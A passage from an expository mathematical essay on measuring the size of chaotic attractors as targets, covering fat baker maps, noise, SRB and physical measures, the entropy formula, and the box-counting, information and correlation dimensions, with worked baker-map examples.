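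Farmer and colleagues know of such sets but think they don't arise as chaotic attractors. They conjecture that the two dimensions are equal for typical chaotic attractors, and find them equal for the baker map. Binnie and colleagues note that all the usual dimensions agree for smooth curves and surfaces.

### Fat attractors

If a target has positive volume, N(ε) must be at least that volume divided by ε^d, so D0 equals d and the deficit is zero. Alexander and Yorke study a chaotic family in which this happens in *Fat baker's transformations* (1984). Their symmetrical baker map cuts a square of side 2 in half, stretches each half to full height and squeezes its width by a factor β.

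When β is below 1/2, a gap separates the two strips, and the dimension is 1 + ln 2/ln(1/β). It is 1.63 at β = 1/3, 1.76 at 0.4 and 1.97 at 0.49. At β = 1/2 the strips exactly fill the square. When β is above 1/2 the strips overlap, so the map sends some pairs of points to the same place, and the attractor is the entire square. Alexander and Yorke call the maps with overlapping strips *fat* and the ones with gaps *skinny*.

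A fat attractor can still be a small target. The map also draws in points from the left and right of the square. Suppose the starting states are spread evenly over a strip 16 units wide and 2 units high, with the square in the middle. The strip has area 32 and the square has area 4, so reaching the square counts as log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A finer resolution adds practically nothing, because the first term of the formula is zero and the constant is the whole score, as it was for Milnor's cubic map.

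Alexander and Yorke are mainly interested in how unevenly orbits can cover the square. For certain values of β, a dimension that accounts for how often orbits visit each part of the square is slightly below 2, even though D0 is exactly 2.

A zero deficit doesn't guarantee a finite score either. If we remove the middle half of an interval, then the middle third of each remaining piece, then the middle quarter, and so on, n rounds leave 2ⁿ pieces with a total length of 1/(n + 1). The length goes to zero, so the plain count is infinite. But the pieces multiply almost as fast as they shrink, so D0 is 1. The score is about 4 bits at 20 bits of resolution and about 10 bits at 1,000. It grows without limit, but too slowly to affect D0, because the definition of D0 only fixes a ratio of logarithms. The "constant" can therefore include any term that grows more slowly than log₂(1/ε).

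### What sets the resolution

Going from 20 to 40 bits of resolution doubles every score in the table, and Lorenz's equations give no reason to choose one value over the other. If we set the resolution to the precision of a measuring instrument, the size of the target would depend on which instrument we used.

Noise is a less arbitrary choice because it belongs to the system. Small random disturbances in real systems blur any structure finer than the disturbances. Ott and Hanson (1981) solved a simple model of a strange attractor with noise and found that, as the noise decreases, the attractor's Cantor structure appears on successively finer scales. *Knowing when to stop* uses the same effect to divide a chaotic system's state space into finitely many cells, on the grounds that noise makes any finer division pointless.

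The baker map makes the effect easy to calculate. Suppose that each step also moves the point sideways by a random amount of at most η. The next step shrinks that displacement to a third, and the one after that to a ninth. The total displacement is therefore at most

η (1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + …) = 1.5η.

The noisy attractor consists of every point within a horizontal distance of 1.5η of the original attractor. Apart from negligible effects at the top and bottom edges, this is the thickened target used to derive the formula, with ε = 1.5η. If η is one millionth of the square's width, the thickened attractor has an area of about 0.018, which corresponds to 5.8 bits. Each threefold reduction in the noise adds 0.585 bits.

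Ott, Yorke and Yorke (1985) conjecture that this scaling holds in general, so that for small noise of size ε, a "generalized volume" of the noisy attractor is proportional to ε raised to the dimension deficit. They show that this is true in several cases. The dimension to use depends on the kind of volume. For the ordinary volume of the thickened set, the covering argument gives D0. A generalized volume that leaves out rarely visited regions would need a dimension that also leaves them out.

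Noise can create a strange attractor in a system that would otherwise settle at a fixed point. In *Chaos from quantum bath fluctuations*, Baud, Ray and colleagues (2026) simulated a model from quantum optics in which a large spin interacts with light in a leaky cavity. If the spin is infinitely large, the leak damps the motion and the system settles at a fixed point. If the spin is finite, the surroundings also disturb the light with random quantum fluctuations. To find the attractor, Baud and colleagues applied the same noise history to 100,000 starting states and recorded where they ended up. When the coupling between spin and light was weak, all the states converged to a single point, whose position depended on the noise. When the coupling was strong enough, they ended up on a strange attractor with a box-counting dimension of about 1.6 in a four-dimensional state space.

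Baud and colleagues also studied a simpler model with two variables. Without noise, its only attractor is a fixed point. Under one noise history, the attractor has a dimension of about 1.5. Averaging over all histories gives a smooth distribution of dimension 2. At 20 bits of resolution, the first term of the formula gives 40 bits for the fixed point, 10 bits for the attractor under one history, and 0 bits for the averaged distribution.

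The middle figure is uncertain because the dimension varied between histories, with a variance of order 0.1. This corresponds to typical differences of about 0.3, or 6 bits at this resolution. Baud and colleagues don't know whether the variation is real or would disappear in more accurate simulations.

The difference between 10 bits and 0 bits depends on what we know about the noise, and a similar difference arises in the noisy baker map. If we know the whole sequence of sideways kicks, we know the total displacement, which is the same for every orbit. The attractor is then the original Cantor set of lines shifted to one side, and its area is still zero. The kicks fill in the gaps between the lines only if we don't know them. Noise can therefore set the resolution if we treat it as random, but if we treat it as a known input, we still have to choose ε some other way.

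## The natural measure: how often each part of the target is visited

The box count gives every part of an attractor equal weight. For the baker map with gaps, it is the same for every p, the height at which the map cuts the square. But p has a large effect on where the system spends its time. If p is 0.9, a typical orbit is in the lower slab 90% of the time, and each step from there takes it to the left strip. After 20 steps there are about a million strips, and the leftmost one contains the orbit 12% of the time. The orbit spends 96% of its time in 0.6% of the strips, the ones it reaches by passing through the upper slab at most four times in 20 steps.

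An orbit can visit every part of an attractor and still spend almost all its time near one point. Hu's *Ergodic Theory of Almost Hyperbolic Systems* describes maps of a closed surface that stretch in one direction and squeeze in another everywhere except at a single fixed point, where they squeeze but don't stretch. Almost every orbit comes arbitrarily close to every point of the surface, so the attractor is the entire surface, which has dimension 2 and scores 0 bits. Yet the share of time that such an orbit spends within any given distance of the fixed point tends to 100%.

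A one-dimensional map has the same property if it acts as x → x + x² near 0 and stretches everywhere else. An orbit that lands at a small distance x from 0 needs about 1/x steps to get away. If landings are spread evenly over a short interval next to 0, the average escape time is proportional to the integral of 1/x, which is infinite. Trips away from 0 have a finite average length, so their share of the total time goes to zero. If the map acts as x → x + x^1.5 near 0, escape takes about 2/√x steps. The average escape time is then finite, and the orbit divides its time between the region near 0 and the rest of the interval.

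To describe the target of such a system, we need to know which states it contains and how often orbits visit each part of it.

### Invariant and physical measures

A probability distribution over states is an *invariant measure* if the system's rule leaves it unchanged, so that the probability of being in any region is the same now as one step later. A chaotic system has infinitely many of them. The baker map has fixed points at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and putting all the probability on either one gives an invariant measure. For every q between 0 and 1, the map also has an invariant measure under which the point is in the lower slab with probability q at each step, independently of the other steps.

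Most of these distributions do not describe an orbit that starts at random in the square. If the starting height y is uniform between 0 and 1, it stays uniform after every step, so the point is in the lower slab with probability p each time. By the law of large numbers, almost every starting state gives an orbit that spends a fraction p of its time there. For p = 0.9, the measure with q = 0.9 describes these orbits. The measure with q = 0.5 describes orbits whose starting states have a total area of zero.

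An invariant measure is a *physical measure* if time averages along orbits agree with it for a set of starting states with positive volume. Birkhoff's ergodic theorem guarantees something weaker. If the invariant measure doesn't split into separate invariant parts, time averages converge to the right values for almost all starting states, where "almost all" is defined by the invariant measure itself. Young stresses in *What are SRB measures, and which dynamical systems have them?* that an attractor with zero volume could therefore satisfy the theorem while every orbit that starts outside the attractor behaves differently.

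The definition also assumes that starting states should be chosen by volume. Ben Ovadia and Burguet (2025), in *Generalized u-Gibbs measures for C^∞ diffeomorphisms*, give three reasons for this choice: experimenters are assumed to pick initial conditions at random by volume, volume reflects the geometry of the space, and frictionless systems preserve it. *Learning the climate of dynamical systems with state-space systems* (2025) leaves the choice open and defines physical measures relative to some fixed reference measure. The choice matters little here because the definition depends only on whether a set of starting states has zero or positive volume, so any density that is positive throughout the basin gives the same physical measures.

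Papers use the term "natural measure" differently. *Multifractal Analysis, Livšic Rigidity, and Fluctuation Theorems for Axiom A Diffeomorphisms* (2026) uses it as a synonym for "physical measure". *The geometric approach for constructing Sinai-Ruelle-Bowen measures* (Climenhaga, Luzzatto and Pesin, 2016) uses it for any limit found by starting with volume, letting the system carry it forward, and averaging over time. The first sense is the one that matters for measuring a target. In that sense, the natural measure of the baker map is the one with q = p.

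### How stretching produces an SRB measure

The baker map's natural measure is very uneven from left to right but uniform from bottom to top, because the map stretches the square vertically. Suppose the starting density rises steadily from 0.5 at the bottom of the square to 1.5 at the top. After n steps, each strip contains one horizontal slice of the original square, stretched to full height. For p = 0.9, the tallest slice after 50 steps was originally only 0.005 high. The starting density hardly changes over such a short distance, so after stretching it is almost constant along the strip.

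Contraction has the opposite effect in the other direction. A strip's width shrinks to a third at every step, but its probability shrinks much more slowly if the orbit stays in the lower slab. If the starting density is uniform, the density in the leftmost strip after 20 steps is about 420 million times its starting value. In the limit, the measure is concentrated on a Cantor set of lines with unequal weights and has no density from left to right.

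A *Sinai–Ruelle–Bowen (SRB) measure* has this structure in general. It must have at least one positive Lyapunov exponent (an average exponential rate at which nearby orbits separate), and its probability must have a density along the *unstable manifolds*. These are the curves or surfaces along which stretching occurs, made of states whose orbits converge when traced backwards in time. In the baker map, they are the vertical lines. Contraction can make the distribution irregular across these manifolds.

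Young describes a construction that follows the same steps. We take a short piece of an unstable manifold, spread probability evenly along it, and let the map carry it forward, lengthening it at each step. If the map stretches neighbouring parts by similar amounts, the density stays between fixed bounds. Averaging over many steps and taking a limit then gives an invariant measure that still has a density along the stretched direction.

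The last step is to get from the attractor to the volume around it. In the baker map's square, the distance between two states at the same height shrinks to a third at every step, so their long-run averages agree. If averages settle for almost every height on a single vertical line, they settle for almost every state in the square. In more complicated systems, the contracting curves are not parallel lines, and mathematicians had to prove that sliding along them never turns a set of positive length into one of zero length. It follows that every SRB measure that doesn't split into separate parts and has no zero exponents is also physical.

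Neither property implies the other. The simplest physical measure that isn't SRB is concentrated on a single attracting fixed point, where nothing stretches. Ben Ovadia and Burguet give an example of an SRB measure that isn't physical. They take a chaotic map of a torus and add a second torus whose coordinates never change. Each point of the second torus has its own SRB measure, but the starting states that share that point have zero volume, so none of these measures is physical.

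Some authors call every physical measure "SRB". Young discourages this because being physical is a single property, which measures on both chaotic attractors and simple equilibria can have, whereas SRB measures also have a definite geometry and satisfy an entropy formula.

### The entropy formula

The *entropy rate* of an invariant measure is the average number of new bits per step that we need to keep following an orbit. For the baker map, we only need to know at each step whether the point is in the lower or the upper slab. Under the measure with parameter q, that takes

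h = q log₂(1/q) + (1 − q) log₂(1/(1 − q)) bits per step.

The map stretches the lower slab by a factor of 1/p and the upper slab by 1/(1 − p). The positive Lyapunov exponent, also in bits per step, is therefore

λ = q log₂(1/p) + (1 − q) log₂(1/(1 − p)).

The two are equal when q = p. For p = 0.9, four invariant measures compare as follows.

| Share of time in the lower slab | Entropy rate | Positive exponent |
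|---|---|---|
| 90% (the natural measure) | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.737 |
| 100% (fixed point at the bottom left) | 0 | 0.152 |
| 0% (fixed point at the top right) | 0 | 3.322 |

The pattern holds for any sufficiently smooth invertible map. Ruelle proved that the entropy rate is at most the sum of the positive exponents, counting an exponent once for each direction that shares it. Later work by Pesin, Ledrappier, Strelcyn and Young showed that, for a measure with at least one positive exponent, the two are equal exactly when the measure is SRB. Young interprets a shortfall as expansion that leaks away. Under the 50% measure, for instance, the map still stretches the upper slab tenfold, but most of the stretched slab lands in parts of the square that are rarely visited.

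The table also shows that the natural measure need not have the highest entropy rate. The 50% measure has the highest rate the map allows, more than twice that of the natural measure, but it describes practically no orbits. The SRB measure instead maximizes the entropy rate minus the sum of the positive exponents, and the maximum is zero.

On the Lorenz attractor, nearby orbits separate by a factor of about a million, or 20 bits, in 15 time units. By the formula, following an orbit at a fixed precision therefore takes about 1.3 new bits per time unit. This rate measures unpredictability within the target, not how small the target is.

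### Which systems have one

Sinai, Ruelle and Bowen settled the question in the 1970s for *uniformly hyperbolic* attractors. At every point of such an attractor, the map stretches some directions by at least a fixed factor and squeezes the rest by at least a fixed factor. If the attractor doesn't consist of separate smaller ones, it has exactly one SRB measure, and time averages agree with that measure for almost every starting state in the basin. Adding random noise to the system blurs the fine structure of the target, and as we reduce the noise to zero, the distribution of states we observe converges to this same natural measure.

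The Hénon map is not uniformly hyperbolic because it folds. Near a fold, a direction that the map has been stretching can become one that it is about to squeeze, which may undo the earlier stretching. Benedicks and Young studied the map with its constants 1.4 and 0.3 replaced by parameters a and b. They proved that for every sufficiently small b > 0, the map has an SRB measure for a set of values of a near 2, and that this set has positive total length. Young writes in *Ergodic Theory of Attractors* that, to her knowledge, these were the first attractors of this nonuniform kind for which anyone had constructed SRB measures. She adds that plotting a long orbit of one of these maps produces essentially a picture of the measure.

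The restriction to a set of parameters is unavoidable. When b is 0, the map reduces to x → 1 − ax² on a line. Every interval of a, however short, contains values for which almost every orbit settles into a repeating cycle. The values for which the map has an invariant measure with a density form another set, which has positive total length. Almost every a belongs to one of these two sets. Any a that leads to a repeating cycle lies in an interval of such values, so a precise enough measurement of a can confirm that it does. No measurement of finite precision can confirm that the map has an invariant density, because every interval around such an a contains values that lead to a cycle.

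Lorenz's equations are known to have an SRB measure at the classical parameters. Tucker proved with computer assistance that their attractor is *singular-hyperbolic*, a type that can contain a steady state, as Lorenz's does, and such attractors have an SRB measure. Caby (2026) explains in *Existence of SRB measures for some Rössler systems* that a computer-assisted proof was possible because the required property survives small changes to the equations. A finite calculation with controlled rounding errors can therefore confirm it.

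Caby studies the Rössler system, another set of three equations, which has a single nonlinear term and folds as the Hénon map does. In November 2026 Caby proved that SRB measures exist for a set of parameters of positive length within 0.00006 of the classical value c = 5.7, the first such proof for any Rössler system. The proof uses a computer to find a parameter at which a stretched curve just touches a contracting one. Earlier theorems then imply that small strange attractors exist at nearby parameters. Nobody has shown that any of these is the large attractor seen in simulations.

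Whether an SRB measure exists at c = 5.7, or at Hénon's 1.4 and 0.3, was still an open question. Caby knows of no specific parameter of an invertible Hénon-like family at which anyone has proved that one exists. The Rössler attractor might instead be a periodic orbit with a very long period and a tiny basin. Galias found such an orbit at parameters less than 2 × 10⁻²² from the classical ones, in a window about 4 × 10⁻³⁸ wide. The narrowness of these windows is evidence that the classical parameters lie outside them. If they don't, the true target is a closed loop, although an orbit could take an enormous time to reach it.

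Other researchers have looked for conditions that guarantee an SRB measure in any system. Marcelo Viana conjectured that a system has one if almost every starting state has only non-zero exponents. Burguet (2021), in *SRB measures for C^∞ surface diffeomorphisms*, proved a stronger result for infinitely smooth, invertible maps of surfaces. Such a map has an SRB measure exactly when the starting states with a positive exponent fill a positive area, and almost all of those states have time averages that agree with some SRB measure. Burguet's first version contained a mistake about the geometry of stretched curves, which he later corrected. In the meantime, Buzzi, Crovisier and Sarig (2022), in *Another proof of Burguet's existence theorem for SRB measures*, proved the existence result in a different way.

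Ben Ovadia and Burguet have since extended the result to every dimension. For infinitely smooth invertible maps, almost every starting state with positive exponents in some directions and negative exponents in all the others is in the basin of an SRB measure. They consider this condition physically testable, since one can try random starting states and see whether nearby orbits separate. Such a test can only suggest that the condition holds, because exponents are limits over infinite time and, as Galias's windows show, a periodic orbit can be hard to detect.

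### When orbits settle on one point, or never settle

Even a simple flow in the plane can have a physical measure that gives a misleading picture of its attractor. In the *figure-eight attractor*, orbits approach a saddle point along one line and leave along another. The two outgoing curves loop round and return to the saddle, forming an 8. Near the saddle, distances grow at rate μ in the outgoing direction and shrink at rate λ in the incoming one. If λ > μ, orbits near the 8 spiral towards it.

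An orbit that arrives at a small distance x from the incoming curve takes time ln(1/x)/μ to leave the saddle's neighbourhood. By then it is about x^(λ/μ) from the outgoing curve, so it starts its next visit much closer to the incoming curve than it started the last. Each visit therefore lasts λ/μ times as long as the one before. If that ratio is 2, the 21st visit lasts about a million times as long as the first. The trip round the rest of the loop always takes about the same time, so the share of time spent near the saddle tends to 100%.

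The physical measure thus puts all its probability on the saddle. It has a positive exponent but zero entropy, so it fails the entropy formula and is not SRB. The two ways of describing the target give very different sizes. At 20 bits of resolution in the plane, the curve that orbits approach scores about 20 bits, while the point where they spend their time scores 40. The 2019 paper *Dirac physical measures on saddle-type fixed points* shows that maps with a physical measure on a single saddle form a topologically negligible set among once-differentiable invertible maps.

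Rufus Bowen's example replaces the one saddle by two, joined by a pair of orbits in the shape of an eye. Orbits inside the eye spiral out towards its edge and visit the two saddles in turn. Jordan, Naudot and Young (2008), in *Higher Order Birkhoff Averages*, work out a symmetric version in which the visits again grow by a constant factor ρ = λ/μ. At the end of each visit, the share of all time so far that the orbit has spent near the saddle it is leaving is approximately

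(1 + ρ⁻² + ρ⁻⁴ + …) / (1 + ρ⁻¹ + ρ⁻² + …) = ρ/(1 + ρ).

For ρ = 2, each saddle's share keeps swinging between one third and two thirds instead of converging, so these orbits have no physical measure. Averaging the averages reduces the swings, but Jordan and colleagues use a theorem of Hardy's to prove that repeating the averaging any finite number of times doesn't eliminate them.

According to *On Takens' Last Problem* (2016), Bowen apparently never published the example, and it became known through Floris Takens. The example depends on two coincidences, because each saddle's outgoing curve must run exactly into the other saddle. Hofbauer and Keller found less contrived cases in the family x → 4tx(1 − x), as *Abundance of wild historic behavior* (2016) recounts. For uncountably many values of t, averages fail to settle for a set of starting states with positive length. Those values of t have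 zero total length, because almost every map in the family has either an attracting cycle or an invariant density.

For infinitely smooth, invertible maps of surfaces, Burguet's theorem shows that averages settle for almost every starting state with a positive exponent, meaning one from which nearby orbits separate exponentially fast. In higher dimensions, exponential separation doesn't guarantee an SRB measure. Ben Ovadia and Burguet combine Bowen's eye with a chaotic map of a torus that runs independently. Every starting state of the combined system has a positive exponent, but the system has no SRB measure.

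The box count still works in all these cases. The outline of Bowen's eye has dimension 1, even though no distribution describes how orbits divide their time along it.

### The attractor always has probability 1

Where a natural measure exists, it is tempting to use it to measure the target, since it is the distribution the system actually settles into. But the natural measure gives the whole attractor probability 1. If we put it into the formula for bits of optimization as the reference measure, the answer is

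log₂(1/1) = 0 bits.

The natural measure is a probability distribution that describes how the system divides its time within the target, so it adds up to 1 whatever the target's size. This holds for a fixed point, a limit cycle, the Lorenz attractor and a chaotic map that fills its entire state space.

The natural measure is a useful reference for a narrower target inside the attractor. A typical Lorenz orbit has X positive half the time, so requiring X to be positive at a given moment is worth exactly one bit. In the baker map with p = 0.9, the left strip is worth log₂(1/0.9) = 0.15 bits under the natural measure, but log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits if the reference is area in the square. The scores differ because the natural measure accounts for how often the system visits the strip without further help. Neither score includes the bits gained by reaching the attractor.

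To count bits of optimization, we compare the natural measure with a reference distribution over the whole basin. The definition of the natural measure uses volume only to determine which sets of starting states are negligible. A count of bits also needs probabilities, so two reference densities that lead to the same natural measure can give different scores. When the attractor has zero volume, the relative entropy is again infinite unless we fix a resolution ε. How fast the score grows as ε shrinks now depends on how unevenly orbits visit the boxes, which the information dimension measures.

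## Information and correlation dimension: the size of the target weighted by visits

Cut the basin into boxes of side ε, and let p be the share of time that a typical orbit spends in a given box. Naming the system's box at a random moment takes, on average,

H(ε) = Σ p log₂(1/p) bits,

where the sum runs over the boxes that the orbit visits. This is the entropy of the natural measure at resolution ε. It grows as the boxes shrink, and the information dimension is its rate of growth:

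D1 = limit of H(ε) / log₂(1/ε) as ε goes to 0.

If orbits visit all N(ε) boxes equally often, H(ε) equals log₂ N(ε), so D1 equals D0. Farmer (1982) applied D1 to chaotic attractors in *Information Dimension and the Probabilistic Structure of Chaos*. He credits the definition to a 1956 paper by Balatoni and Rényi, who called it "the dimension of a probability distribution".

Uneven visits don't always lower D1. If a system spends 90% of its time in one half of a limit cycle, H(ε) is about half a bit lower at every resolution, but it still grows at the same rate as ε shrinks. More generally, Rényi proved that every distribution with a continuous density in d dimensions has D1 = d. Farmer explains this intuitively by noting that a continuous density looks uniform under enough magnification, so halving ε eventually splits each box into 2^d equally likely ones.

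D1 falls below D0 only if the unevenness recurs at smaller and smaller scales. In one of Farmer's examples, the middle third of an interval gets about 77% of the probability and the outer thirds share the rest. Each third is then divided in the same proportions, and so on forever. Every part of the interval has some probability, so D0 is 1. But identifying the next third takes only one bit on average, instead of log₂ 3 = 1.585. D1 is therefore 1/1.585 = 0.631, the same as for an evenly weighted Cantor set, which leaves out most of the interval.

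### Why D0 ≥ D1 ≥ D2

The correlation dimension D2 comes from a different experiment. Observe the system at two random moments, far enough apart to be independent, and let C(ε) be the chance that the two states lie within ε of each other. Then

D2 = limit of log C(ε) / log ε as ε goes to 0.

The chance that both states fall in the same box is Σ p², and it shrinks with the same exponent. Both dimensions belong to a family that Rényi introduced, with one member for each number q:

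D_q = limit of [1/(1 − q)] log₂(Σ p^q) / log₂(1/ε).

At q = 0 every visited box contributes 1 to the sum, which gives the box count. At q = 2 the sum is the probability that two points, chosen independently according to the natural measure, fall in the same box. The formula is undefined at q = 1, but as q approaches 1 it tends to the information dimension, D1. A larger q gives more weight to the boxes that orbits visit most.

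The dimensions can only go down as q increases. To see why for the first three, choose a box by looking where the system is at a random moment, so that each box comes up with its own probability p. The average of 1/p is then Σ p × (1/p) = N(ε), and the average of p is Σ p². The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so

log₂ N(ε) ≥ H(ε) ≥ log₂(1/Σ p²).

Dividing the three entropies by log₂(1/ε) gives D0 ≥ D1 ≥ D2. For two boxes with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the entropies are 1, 0.469 and 0.286 bits. If the boxes are equally likely, all three are 1 bit.

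### Relative entropy at a finite resolution

To compare the natural measure with uniform volume at a finite resolution, we cut both distributions into the same boxes. With a unit cube as the basin, each box has probability ε^d under uniform volume, so the relative entropy is

Σ p log₂(p / ε^d) = d log₂(1/ε) − H(ε).

For small ε, H(ε) is roughly D1 log₂(1/ε) plus a constant h. Hence

bits(ε) = (d − D1) log₂(1/ε) − h.

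This is the box-counting formula with D1 in place of D0. The score now depends on where the system spends its time as well as on which boxes it can reach.

Rényi (1959), in *On the dimension and entropy of probability distributions*, called the constant h the d-dimensional entropy, where d is the dimension of the distribution (here D1), not of the state space. It is what remains of H(ε) after we subtract the part that grows as ε shrinks. For a target of eight equally likely isolated points, D1 is 0 and h is the ordinary entropy, 3 bits. For a smooth density that fills the state space, D1 is the full dimension and h is the differential entropy. The growing term in the score then disappears, leaving the usual finite relative entropy.

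*Entropy and Source Coding for Integer-Dimensional Singular Random Variables* points out that, for distributions between these two cases, h can depend on the position of the grid. Suppose the target is the diagonal of the unit square, with probability spread evenly along it. In an n-by-n grid, the diagonal crosses n boxes, each with probability 1/n, so h is 0. If we shift the grid sideways by half a box, the diagonal crosses about 2n boxes, each with probability 1/(2n), so h is 1 bit. One remedy that removes this dependence is to use the division with the lowest entropy among all divisions into pieces no wider than ε, which gives the same D1.

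A measure with no density can still have D1 = d. Charusaie, Amini and Rini (2020), in *Compressibility Measures for Affinely Singular Random Vectors*, credit Csiszár with a proof that D1 is always below d for such measures, but the claim needs extra conditions. A counterexample uses the set of zero length with D0 = 1, made by removing the middle half of an interval, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. If the pieces at each stage have equal probability, the distribution has no density, but D1 is also 1.

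### Bits of description per bit of precision

Suppose we want to compress the state of a system, recorded to a precision of log₂(1/ε) bits in each coordinate. If we give short codes to the boxes that the system visits often and longer codes to the others, the average code length can be within one bit of H(ε). As ε shrinks, each further bit of precision in every coordinate therefore adds D1 bits of storage on average. On a limit cycle it adds one bit, even if the state has a hundred coordinates.

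*Optimal Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing* (Wu and Verdú, 2012) lists several equivalent definitions of D1 that don't involve boxes. One uses the rate-distortion function, the smallest number of bits that can describe a random quantity with a given average squared error. For small errors, this number grows by D1 bits each time the typical error halves. Another uses the probability of a small ball around a random state. D1 is the rate at which the average logarithm of that probability falls as the ball shrinks, while D2 uses the logarithm of the average probability.

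Wu and Verdú mainly study how to recover a long list of numbers from fewer measurements. Suppose each number is exactly 0 with probability 90% and otherwise comes from a continuous density on an interval. Then D0 is 1, because the possible values fill the interval. D1 is 0.1, the weight of the continuous part, and D2 is 0, because two such numbers are both exactly 0 with probability 81%. Wu and Verdú show that D1 sets the limit for recovery. Slightly more than n/10 linear measurements are enough to reconstruct n such numbers with a vanishing chance of error, but fewer than n/10 are not.

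Farmer compares two observers of a chaotic attractor. One knows how often the system visits each box, and an isolated measurement gives this observer about D1 bits of information per bit of instrument precision. The other knows only which boxes contain part of the attractor, treats them as equally likely, and so expects about D0 bits. D0 and D1 can differ greatly.

### The baker map with p = 0.9

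Take the baker map with gaps, whose two strips are each a third of the square wide, and let orbits spend 90% of their time in the lower slab. At ε = 3⁻ⁿ, each of the 2ⁿ strips is exactly one column of boxes. The natural measure is uniform from bottom to top, so naming the height takes n log₂ 3 bits whatever p is. Naming the column means naming the last n slabs, at the map's entropy rate of 0.469 bits each. Therefore

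D1 = 1 + 0.469 / 1.585 = 1.296.

Two independent orbits are in the same slab at a given step with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the same argument gives

D2 = 1 + log₂(1/0.82) / log₂ 3 = 1.181.

At ε = 3⁻²⁰, or 31.7 bits of resolution, the three dimensions give the scores below. The constants are all zero for this map and grid, so the scores are exact apart from rounding.

| Dimension used | Value | Deficit | Bits at ε = 3⁻²⁰ |
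|---|---|---|---|
| D0 (which boxes) | 1.631 | 0.369 | 11.7 |
| D1 (average over visits) | 1.296 | 0.704 | 22.3 |
| D2 (chance of a shared box) | 1.181 | 0.819 | 26.0 |

The set count of 11.7 bits measures how unlikely it is that a state chosen at random from the square lands in a box containing part of the attractor. The count does not depend on how often the system visits each box.

The D1 count of 22.3 bits is the information the natural measure gives about the system's position. Naming one box in the whole square takes 63.4 bits. This falls to 51.7 bits if we know which boxes contain the attractor and give them names of equal length, and to an average of 41.1 bits if we also know how often the system visits each one. Of the 22.3 bits, 11.7 come from the system being on the attractor and 10.6 from its visits being unevenly spread over it.

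The D1 count is an average, so the system's score at a particular moment can be quite different. An orbit that has spent its last 20 steps in the lower slab is in the leftmost strip and scores 28.7 bits. Each step in the upper slab lowers the score by 3.17 bits, so an orbit with the typical two upper steps scores 22.3. In the rarest strip, which requires 20 upper steps in a row, the score is about −35 bits, because the system goes there far less often than a uniformly random state would.

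Counting boxes also gives nearly the D1 count if we ignore the rarely visited ones. The system spends 96% of its time in the strips reached with at most four upper steps. These strips occupy only 1.8 millionths of the square, which gives a score of 19.1 bits instead of 11.7. As the resolution gets finer, the score per bit of resolution for such a high-probability set approaches 0.704, the deficit for D1. D1 is therefore the box-counting dimension of what remains after we discard a small, fixed share of the visits, chosen to leave as few boxes as possible.

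The D2 count is 26.0 bits because two independent observations of the system are about 66 million times as likely to share a box as two points chosen uniformly from the square, and log₂ of 66 million is 26.0. The most visited boxes contribute most of these coincidences, which is why this count is the highest of the three. As q increases further, the family's count approaches the 28.7 bits of the leftmost strip.

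If p is 0.5 instead, the system visits all the strips equally often. All three dimensions are then 1.631, and all three counts are 11.7 bits.

### A target that fills the square

In the map with gaps, box-counting misses part of the concentration. There is another baker map for which it misses all of it. William and Carol Hoover study this map because it imitates computer simulations of fluids that a thermostat keeps in a steady flow. Hoover and Hoover (2019), in *Random Walk Equivalence to the Compressible Baker Map*, give its equations. With the axes swapped to match the earlier map, they are

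(x, y) goes to (x/3, 3y/2) if y is below 2/3,

(x, y) goes to ((1 + 2x)/3, 3y − 2) otherwise.

The map squeezes the lower two thirds of the square to a third of its width and stretches it 1.5 times to full height. It squeezes the upper third to two thirds of its width and stretches it threefold, also to full height. The two strips fill the square without overlapping, so the attractor is the whole square, D0 is 2, and the set count is 0 bits at every resolution.

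The visits are very uneven. The map halves the area of the lower slab and doubles the area of the upper one, so a uniform density of 1 becomes 2 on the left third of the square and 1/2 on the rest. After two steps, the strips have densities of 4, 1, 1 and 1/4.

A typical orbit is in the lower slab two thirds of the time. The base-2 logarithm of the density around it therefore rises by 1 with probability 2/3 and falls by 1 with probability 1/3, an average gain of 1/3 bit per step. The total average gain after n steps, n/3 bits, is the relative entropy between the distribution at that point and the uniform one, so the system gains 10 bits in 30 steps. Hoover, Hoover and Smith (2022), in *Nonequilibrium Time Reversibility with Maps and Walks*, describe the same process as a contraction, in which a small area moving with an orbit shrinks on average by the factor 2^(−t/3) in t steps.

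The gain continues forever, so the natural measure has no density. All its probability lies on a set of vertical lines with zero total area, although these lines come arbitrarily close to every point of the square.

The information dimension follows from two averages. Naming the slab takes 0.918 bits per step, the entropy of a choice with chances 2/3 and 1/3. Meanwhile the map narrows a strip by a factor of 3 with probability 2/3 and by a factor of 1.5 with probability 1/3, or 1.252 bits per step on average. The stretched direction contributes 1, so

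D1 = 1 + 0.918 / 1.252 = 1.7337.

*Divergent Predictive States* (2021) explains the same formula, entropy divided by contraction, by treating the baker map's stretched coordinate as a source of random choices. The deficit is 0.266, or about 8.4 bits at ε = 3⁻²⁰. Box-counting gives zero bits for the same target.

D2 is lower again. Two states are both in the left strip with probability 4/9 and both in the right strip with probability 1/9, and each strip is a squeezed copy of the whole. If C(ε) shrinks as ε^D in the horizontal direction, then

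(4/9) 3^D + (1/9) 1.5^D = 1,

so D is 0.60 and D2 is 1.60. Hoover and Hoover (2019), in *2020 Ian Snook Prize Problem*, report a numerical value of 1.60 ± 0.01.

D2 also gives a rough estimate of how long a computer can run the map before rounding forces the orbit to repeat. If the computer rounds states to a spacing δ, two states coincide with probability about δ^D2. By the reasoning of the birthday problem, the first repeat should come after about δ^(−D2/2) steps. In double-precision arithmetic this is about 6 trillion steps, and the Hoovers found a cycle of 2.1 trillion. The estimate isn't reliable, though. For an area-preserving baker map, with D2 = 2, it gives about 10¹⁶ steps, but they found a cycle of only 3.4 trillion.

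### The dispute over 1.7337 and 1.7897

The Hoovers obtained three different values for the information dimension of their map: 1.7337, 1.7415 and 1.7897. The Kaplan–Yorke formula, which uses only Lyapunov exponents, also gives the first value. They offered $1,000 for the best explanation of the differences. *The Simplest Viscous Flow* (2021) reports that they received no suitable entries, so they offered the prize again.

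To get 1.7897, the Hoovers start with a uniform density, apply the map n times and use boxes of side 3⁻ⁿ. One step puts probabilities of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 in three equal columns. The entropy of these probabilities divided by log₂ 3 is 0.7897, and this ratio is exactly the same for every n. The vertical direction contributes the remaining 1.

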